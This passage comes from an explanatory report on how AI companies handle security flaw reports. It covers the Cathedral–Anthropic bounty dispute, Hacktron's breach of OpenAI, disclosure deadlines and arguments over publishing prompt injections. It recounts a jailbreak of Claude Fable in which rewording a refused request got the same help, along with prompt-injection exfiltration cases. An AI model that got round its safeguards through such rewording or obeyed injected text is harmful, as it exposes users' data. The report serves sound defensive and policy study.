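- Few systems warned people about evidence that is illegal to possess or send, such as sexual images of children.

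Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two forms, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, asked whether the researcher had published or was about to. Staff need to know this to decide what to fix first. In the Slack and Notion cases, publication followed within two weeks of the report.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't take a report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. A short report needs six fields, and a full one can have up to 30. The system produces a file that other software can read and suggests companies, databases and government bodies to send it to. By default it doesn't store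 reports, so an attacker who broke into it wouldn't find a collection of unpatched flaws.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, the CERT Coordination Center and the research organisation MITRE advised on the system's design. Several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it. This is a step towards the shared reporting proposed in 2025, but the commitment doesn't require a company to act on a report or tell its competitors about it.

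The cases since 2023 suggest that FLARE-AI would help with only some of the delays. OpenAI and Notion's outside reviewers both received reports and rejected them, and a better form might not have changed their minds. The system would help more with flaws like the one in "Comment and Control", where a single report could have alerted every maker of a similar agent.

Sharing also creates a new risk, because a company that fixes its product quickly may want to publish while a slower competitor's users are still exposed. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the experts they consulted were from North America and Europe, so the form may suit researchers elsewhere less well.

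### Cathedral and the limits of good faith

In October 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral tested what good faith means in practice. Cathedral was a security startup founded only months earlier by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours while working under Anthropic's bug bounty. The agents exploited flaws in outside business software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales, and did not use prompt injection.

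凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, reports that the agents reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. In a draft report, Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American companies, because ordinary office software had exposed one of the most advanced of them. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

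Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. Cathedral's agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's AI code or its model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic says it cut off access the same day.

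Anthropic's rules contain several tests of good faith, and it is unclear whether Cathedral met all of them. One is that researchers must have the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting flaws. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and to the government, so it also had a commercial motive. Novee had one too, yet Anthropic thanked it in an advisory. A strict reading of the rule would exclude most security firms that report flaws to Anthropic.

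The rules on data are more useful here. Researchers may go no further than they need to prove that a flaw exists, and must not deliberately read messages. One record from each system would probably have been enough proof. The agents probably didn't open Slack conversations about advanced models by accident, though Cathedral may have needed a few lines as proof. The published accounts don't include the number of records the agents opened, which would help settle the argument more than either side's description.

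AI agents make it harder for researchers to access only the minimum data necessary. A researcher testing by hand can stop at the first salary they see, but one who uses agents has to set that limit beforehand. In its rules, Anthropic asks for proof that AI-written reports are valid but doesn't explain how to keep an agent from reading too much.

Anthropic's most serious charge is that Cathedral didn't disclose all its activity. A company needs a full account to know which staff and customers to warn, and Anthropic's rules require researchers to report even accidental access. Anthropic could check Cathedral's account against its own logs, but outsiders can't see them. Under the bounty's terms, Anthropic also both makes the accusation and judges it. Neither 凤凰网 nor Tangermann reports that Anthropic has sued. Anthropic couldn't have protected Cathedral completely, because its promises don't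 bind the supplier whose software the agents exploited.

Even if Cathedral broke the rules, it found a real weakness. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now runs security at Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He judged the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Four months earlier, Stamos had organised a public letter against the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models, so he is unlikely to have criticised the company out of hostility. Anthropic closed the routes Cathedral had used and switched off the software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

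### Claude Fable and the question of what counts as a flaw

Stamos's letter concerned a disagreement over whether a reported behaviour was a flaw. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, though the company disagreed that the government's security concern justified the order. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

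The concern came from a jailbreak that Amazon had found in Fable. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the jailbreak let the model write proofs of concept, short programs that show that a flaw is real. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the administration about it. Anthropic then gave a copy of the findings to Katie Moussouris, who had criticised OpenAI's bounty rules in 2023. Moussouris says Anthropic didn't pay her.

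Willison (2026) quoted an article in The Atlantic in which Moussouris described a test of Fable. The testers gave the model deliberately insecure code. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the testers finished the job with some manual steps. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended", because people who defend software need to find and repair its flaws.

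The government's concern has some basis. Anthropic had apparently trained Fable to refuse one request, and the testers got much the same help by rewording it. Under most definitions, that counts as bypassing a safeguard. An attacker can also use a proof of concept as the starting point for a real attack.

But the refusal may have been the mistake. Defenders depend on proofs of concept, and Anthropic's own bounty rejects reports without a working one. Moussouris argued that no change could block this use without making the model worse for defenders. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the behaviour didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. Moussouris and Stamos have the better argument if her description of the behaviour is accurate, though the government may have had information it didn't publish.

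An independent expert defended Anthropic in nearly the same words that Slack and Google had used to reject outsiders' reports. The cases differ because closing Antigravity's image leak would have taken very little away from programmers, while stopping Fable from fixing insecure code would have meant removing something Anthropic's customers were paying for.

The administration responded by calling Moussouris a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. She had helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty. Nearly 150 security leaders signed Stamos's letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government was also setting up a clearinghouse that would probably sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Officials would then have a regular role in decisions about such reports, which companies' own staff had mostly made until then.

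## Why companies fix, delay or stay silent

A company that leaves a data leak open saves engineering time, while its users bear most of the risk. Researchers faced the same problem with ordinary software long before chatbots existed, and responded by setting deadlines after which they would publish the flaws. The deadlines probably make vendors patch sooner, though the evidence is less settled than it looks. With AI products, companies also can't reliably stop a model from following instructions planted in the text it reads, and AI has made flaws so easy to find that staff struggle to check all the reports.

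### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

Under full disclosure, a researcher gives everybody the details of a flaw at once. Users can protect themselves and the vendor has to hurry, but attackers learn about the flaw too. Under what its supporters called responsible disclosure, the researcher tells only the vendor and publishes after a fix, which in practice lets the vendor choose the publication date.

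Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) accused vendors of using this arrangement to delay fixes, "sometimes for years", while criminals rediscovered the same flaws. The word "responsible" also made anyone who published early look careless. Google proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. It later explained that the limit was meant to warn users of a danger while they could still avoid it, for instance by switching off a service, and not to punish slow vendors. This reasoning applies well to AI assistants, since a user can often disconnect a mailbox long before the vendor fixes the flaw.

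In February 2015, Google began giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before its researchers publish it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, uses the same deadline. Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timing for over a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. If attackers are already using a flaw, Google's researchers may publish after seven days, as Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors* reported.

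Project Zero also publishes the details of a flaw if the vendor won't fix it, because the vendor has in effect said that the report isn't a security matter. A vendor that takes that position can't reasonably ask for secrecy. Under Project Zero's rule, Rehberger was free to publish the ChatGPT image leak once OpenAI called image display a feature, and PromptArmor was free to publish the Slack leak once Slack called it "intended behavior".

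In November 2026 Project Zero made its disclosure deadline stricter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish 90 days after each report, whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. The period will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Waiting protects users less than it used to because AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Anthropic shortened its deadlines for other people's software three days after Project Zero's announcement.

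A fixed date also stops a vendor from gaining time by not answering, as OpenAI did with Tenable, because the researcher can publish without a reply.

### Who pays for a slow repair

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu modelled how a vendor responds to a disclosure deadline. In their model, a planner acting for the public decides how long the vendor may work on a patch before the flaw becomes public. This deadline affects how fast the vendor works and how good the patch is.

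A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why a vendor left alone tends to be slow. Suppose Mara's vendor can fix a leak in t days at a cost of $900,000 ÷ t, because a faster repair takes more engineers away from other work. Each day the leak stays open causes an expected $1,000 of harm. The vendor bears only a share s of that harm, through refunds and lost customers. Its own cost is

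C(t) = 900,000/t + 1,000 × s × t,

which is lowest when t = √(900/s). A vendor that bore all the harm (s = 1) would take 30 days. If it bears a ninth, it takes 90.

| Days to fix | Cost of repair | Harm from the leak | Vendor's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $33,333 | $60,000 |
| 90 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Waiting saves the vendor about $13,300 and raises the total cost by $40,000. A 30-day deadline would change the vendor's decision if missing it caused more than $13,300 in damage to the vendor's reputation. But publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers and increase the daily harm, so deadlines work best when vendors nearly always meet them.

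Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports typically describe one part of a longer attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found the flaw alone. This is less reassuring for prompt injection, where the attacker may need little more than an email or a web page. Project Zero also says that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer those that need little extra work, such as design flaws. But a company can fix an AI service on its own servers for everyone at once, so users may be exposed only very briefly. Notion, for example, fixed the flaw in its document edits on the night PromptArmor published it.

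A launch date makes it more tempting to delay a fix. Postponing a feature costs the company sales immediately, while a leak costs it nothing until somebody finds it. Once customers depend on the feature, restricting it becomes expensive too. The best time to fix a flaw is therefore before launch, but outsiders usually can't test the product then. Launch pressure could explain why Anthropic released Cowork with an upload path it had already acknowledged as a flaw, though outsiders can't see how the company made that decision.

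The same imbalance helps explain silent fixes, because announcing a flaw embarrasses the company while most of the benefit goes to customers. Project Zero has tried to make such silence harder. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team discloses, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has made a report. The team now routinely lists the vendor, product and date. Willis was mainly concerned with makers of chips and other components, whose patches can take a long time to reach people's devices. A similar list for AI services would let customers see how long a report had been waiting, even if the company never mentioned it.

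### Whether publication speeds up patches

The best-known evidence comes from the early 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws, and the CERT Coordination Center, which passes researchers' reports to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than the rest.

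The "137% more likely" figure probably means that publicity led vendors to patch flaws sooner, not that they would have ignored most flaws without it. In the data the team later shared, vendors eventually patched at least 93% of the flaws.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reexamined that data. Before any adjustment, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than privately reported ones. The blog suggests that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that vendors took about 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws.

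That conclusion looks doubtful. The blogger used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a patch is to arrive at each moment. A positive coefficient in such a model normally means a faster patch, so private reports, whose coefficient is positive on average, would be patched faster. The coefficient for open-source vendors is also positive, and Arora and colleagues found that those vendors were quicker. The blogger calls part of the calculation "hand waving" and rates the model as very poor, so the analysis doesn't refute the original study, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts for severity.

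Project Zero's results cover a much longer period. By July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had patched 95.5% of them, all but 95, before publication. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. Project Zero picked those two examples, and it had no group of similar flaws without a deadline to compare. Some vendors also told it that they were putting its reports ahead of other people's, so part of the improvement may have disadvantaged researchers who set no deadline.

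The studies and Project Zero's record make it likely that a credible threat of publication speeds up repairs, but they don't give a reliable figure for how much. The effect may also differ in size for AI products. Vendors in the early 2000s mostly had to send customers a patch and test it on many kinds of computer, while OpenAI can change ChatGPT's link check on its own servers. AI companies should therefore be able to respond faster to publicity, but they don't always do so, as the eight months of publicity about ChatGPT's image leak showed.

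### What Hacktron earned

In September 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron revealed that they had broken into OpenAI's systems with the help of Claude Opus 5. They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login work for several services, and did not use prompt injection. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they reached internal systems in under three days. They took over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several employees, then got into an internal code repository, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (The Hacker News, 2026).

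The team spent less than $3,000 on Claude and received a $6,500 bounty, according to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (2026). If all three worked for three full days, they each earned roughly $390 a day after paying for the model. OpenAI had raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). The team's bounty was 6.5% of that maximum, but about eleven times the average reward of $590.95 that DIGIT had reported that spring.

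The $6,500 bounty seems low for access to employees' accounts and internal code. OpenAI may have paid less because the attack began in a forum rather than in one of its main products. A thief would probably have valued the access far more, but bounties generally can't outbid thieves. They work by giving honest people permission to look for flaws and some reason to do it. The $3,000 is more worrying, because it is close to what the same attack would have cost a criminal with similar skills.

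Security firms can gain publicity and partnerships from finding a flaw, as well as a bounty. CBS News covered the break-in twice in five days, in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) and *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). On 6 November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron advertises the partnership in a banner above its posts, including Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog*.

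Hacktron has much to gain from attention, so it has a reason to pick famous targets and striking headlines. It sells AI-assisted testing, and "72 hours" also advertises that product. The finding itself looks sound, because the team demonstrated its access by opening a pull request and OpenAI paid.

An outsider's work probably prompted this change in OpenAI's practice, since the partnership came seven weeks after the break-in and covers a similar weakness. But the partnership also turns outside researchers into contractors, who can see more of OpenAI's systems but may be less free to publish. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with Cathedral, the firm in dispute with Anthropic, and announced a joint "security sprint" on 2 November.

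### More reports than staff can check

Cheap testing changes who finds it worthwhile to look for flaws. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* advertises an AI-run test for $350 and compares it with competitors' tests at $4,000. At an average reward of $591, the $350 test breaks even if it finds a flaw about 59% of the time, while a $4,000 test would lose money even if it found one flaw every time. These are a seller's prices, and a few large rewards could change the calculation, but the figures suggest that many more people can now afford to look for flaws.

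The work still takes some human skill. In an earlier Hacktron experiment, Claude Opus wrote an attack on an outdated version of the Chrome browser, which cost $2,283 in usage fees. A researcher spent about 20 hours helping it when it got stuck.

Some of the extra reports are worthless, and these have already led companies to tighten their bounty rules. But AI also finds serious flaws. Google's analysis found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (Kovacs, 2026). Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The team could no longer keep up with negotiating over each one, which is partly why it adopted a fixed date.

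A modest increase in reports can overwhelm a triage team. Suppose Mara's vendor can check 20 reports a day and receives 18. If the number rises by a third, to 24, the backlog grows by four every working day. After 60 working days, 240 reports are waiting. A new report then waits 12 working days, or about 16 calendar days, before an engineer sees it, which is more than half of a 30-day deadline.

When Project Zero consulted vendors about shorter deadlines, some feared that they would have to fix its reports before more dangerous ones from people who set no deadline. Vendors also said that some might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages to give them time to adapt. That is a fair compromise, but it depends on vendors hiring staff or automating triage in the meantime.

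OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI triages almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person gets involved. Those alerts come from OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems. AI could also sort bug reports by spotting duplicates and reproducing the attacks they describe. But a report about prompt injection usually contains a working injection, so the model that reads it would need the same protection as Mara's assistant.

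### Bargury's case against private reporting

Michael Bargury argues that researchers shouldn't report most prompt injections privately at all. The argument, in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, goes roughly like this:

1. A company can block one injected prompt, but another will work, often on the same day.
2. Calling the flaw "fixed" therefore gives users a false sense of safety.
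3. The real danger comes from what the company lets its agent do. An attacker who controls the agent can do the same things, so the company has chosen a balance between power and risk.
4. Customers can judge that choice only if they see realistic examples of what can go wrong.

Bargury concludes that a successful injection is a demonstration, not a bug to patch, and that researchers should treat it like malware and share it publicly as soon as possible. Nobody privately reports each new virus to Microsoft, because a computer that can run any program can also run harmful ones.

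The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran strongly support the first premise. The second premise follows for point fixes.

A company can close an exfiltration channel without having to recognise the prompt injection that exploits it. OpenAI did this when it stopped ChatGPT from adding data to links. Radware found a way around the ban, but it suited only short secrets. Companies can reduce the risk to users in this way, often with little loss of capability, for example by blocking outside images in a coding agent.

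Bargury accepts part of this reply, acknowledging that vendors can make risky choices without realising it, and writes that disclosures "should be about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt". Most of the leaks that Rehberger, Radware and Aim Labs reported would still merit a private report, because an exfiltration channel is part of the architecture and the injected text only served to show that the channel was open.

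The malware comparison is also imperfect. Defenders share a virus's digital fingerprint so that others can block exact copies, but an attacker can reword an injection in seconds, so publishing its exact text gives defenders little they can use. And when a virus exploits a flaw in Windows, researchers do report that flaw privately to Microsoft.

Bargury's argument is most convincing for agents with very broad powers, such as Claude Computer Use, which Rehberger tricked with a fake "support tool". Closing one channel would not have made that agent safe. Publishing the demonstration helped people decide whether to use the agent, while secrecy would mainly have protected the product's image.

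### Why companies repeat mistakes

Incentives explain why a company might delay a repair, but they don't as easily explain why it pays for one and then releases another product with the same flaw. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, drew a distinction that may help explain this. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error but keeps the rule that produced it, while in double-loop learning it also changes the rule. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets cold is an example of single-loop learning, and asking whether 20 degrees is the right setting is an example of double-loop learning.

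OpenAI added its link check to the macOS app in 2024. It went further when it stopped trusting whole domains and began checking exact addresses. Anthropic made a comparable change when it decided to treat allowing a domain as allowing everything an agent can do there.

The distinction is useful but hard to test, because almost any change can fit either description. Microsoft changed a rule for Copilot when it decided to block image leaks as a class, yet EchoLeak still got data out through an image. A more practical test is whether the change affects people who never handled the original report. OpenAI's first link check failed that test, because other teams launched products without it.

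A simpler explanation is that the other teams never heard about the flaw. If so, the company needs a shared checklist more than a new way of thinking. A checklist wouldn't help if the teams knew and launched anyway, but outsiders usually can't tell which happened.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied organisations that know about a danger and carry on. NASA officials repeatedly approved space shuttle flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. In 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) describes Vaughan's idea as firm rules coming to seem like suggestions.

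Rehberger applied the idea of normalization of deviance to AI in December 2025. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he warns that companies are gradually coming to rely on model outputs they should treat as untrusted. Two of his reasons, according to daily.dev's summary in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, are that competition pushes companies to release risky agents and that people mistake the absence of attacks for security. Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes serious economic harm.

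The space shuttle shows why an absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If each flight had a probability p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − p)²⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 12%. The 24 successes therefore could not rule out a nearly one-in-eight chance of disaster on each flight. Past safety is even weaker evidence about prompt injection, because attackers choose when to act. Companies could learn little from a quiet 2024 about the risk in 2026, when criminals were building tools to target agents.

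Other parts of the comparison fit less well. Vaughan's idea applies only when an organisation gradually relaxes a standard, but in early 2023 AI companies had hardly any standards for prompt injection. Many of their controls have since become stricter, such as OpenAI's link check and Google's rules for trusting a project's folder. The idea fits Antigravity better, because Google had already fixed the image leak in several products when it launched Antigravity with the same leak and listed it as a known issue.

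Even there, ordinary incentives may be enough to explain the delay. A company that sees a danger but finds the repair inconvenient should act once publicity makes waiting more damaging. If it has stopped seeing the danger, publicity alone shouldn't change its behaviour much, and it may take an accident to do so. Anthropic confirmed its plan to change Cowork within days of PromptArmor's article, which fits the incentive explanation better. Antigravity's leak stayed open after several researchers publicised it, so Rehberger's warning may be closer to the truth for that product.
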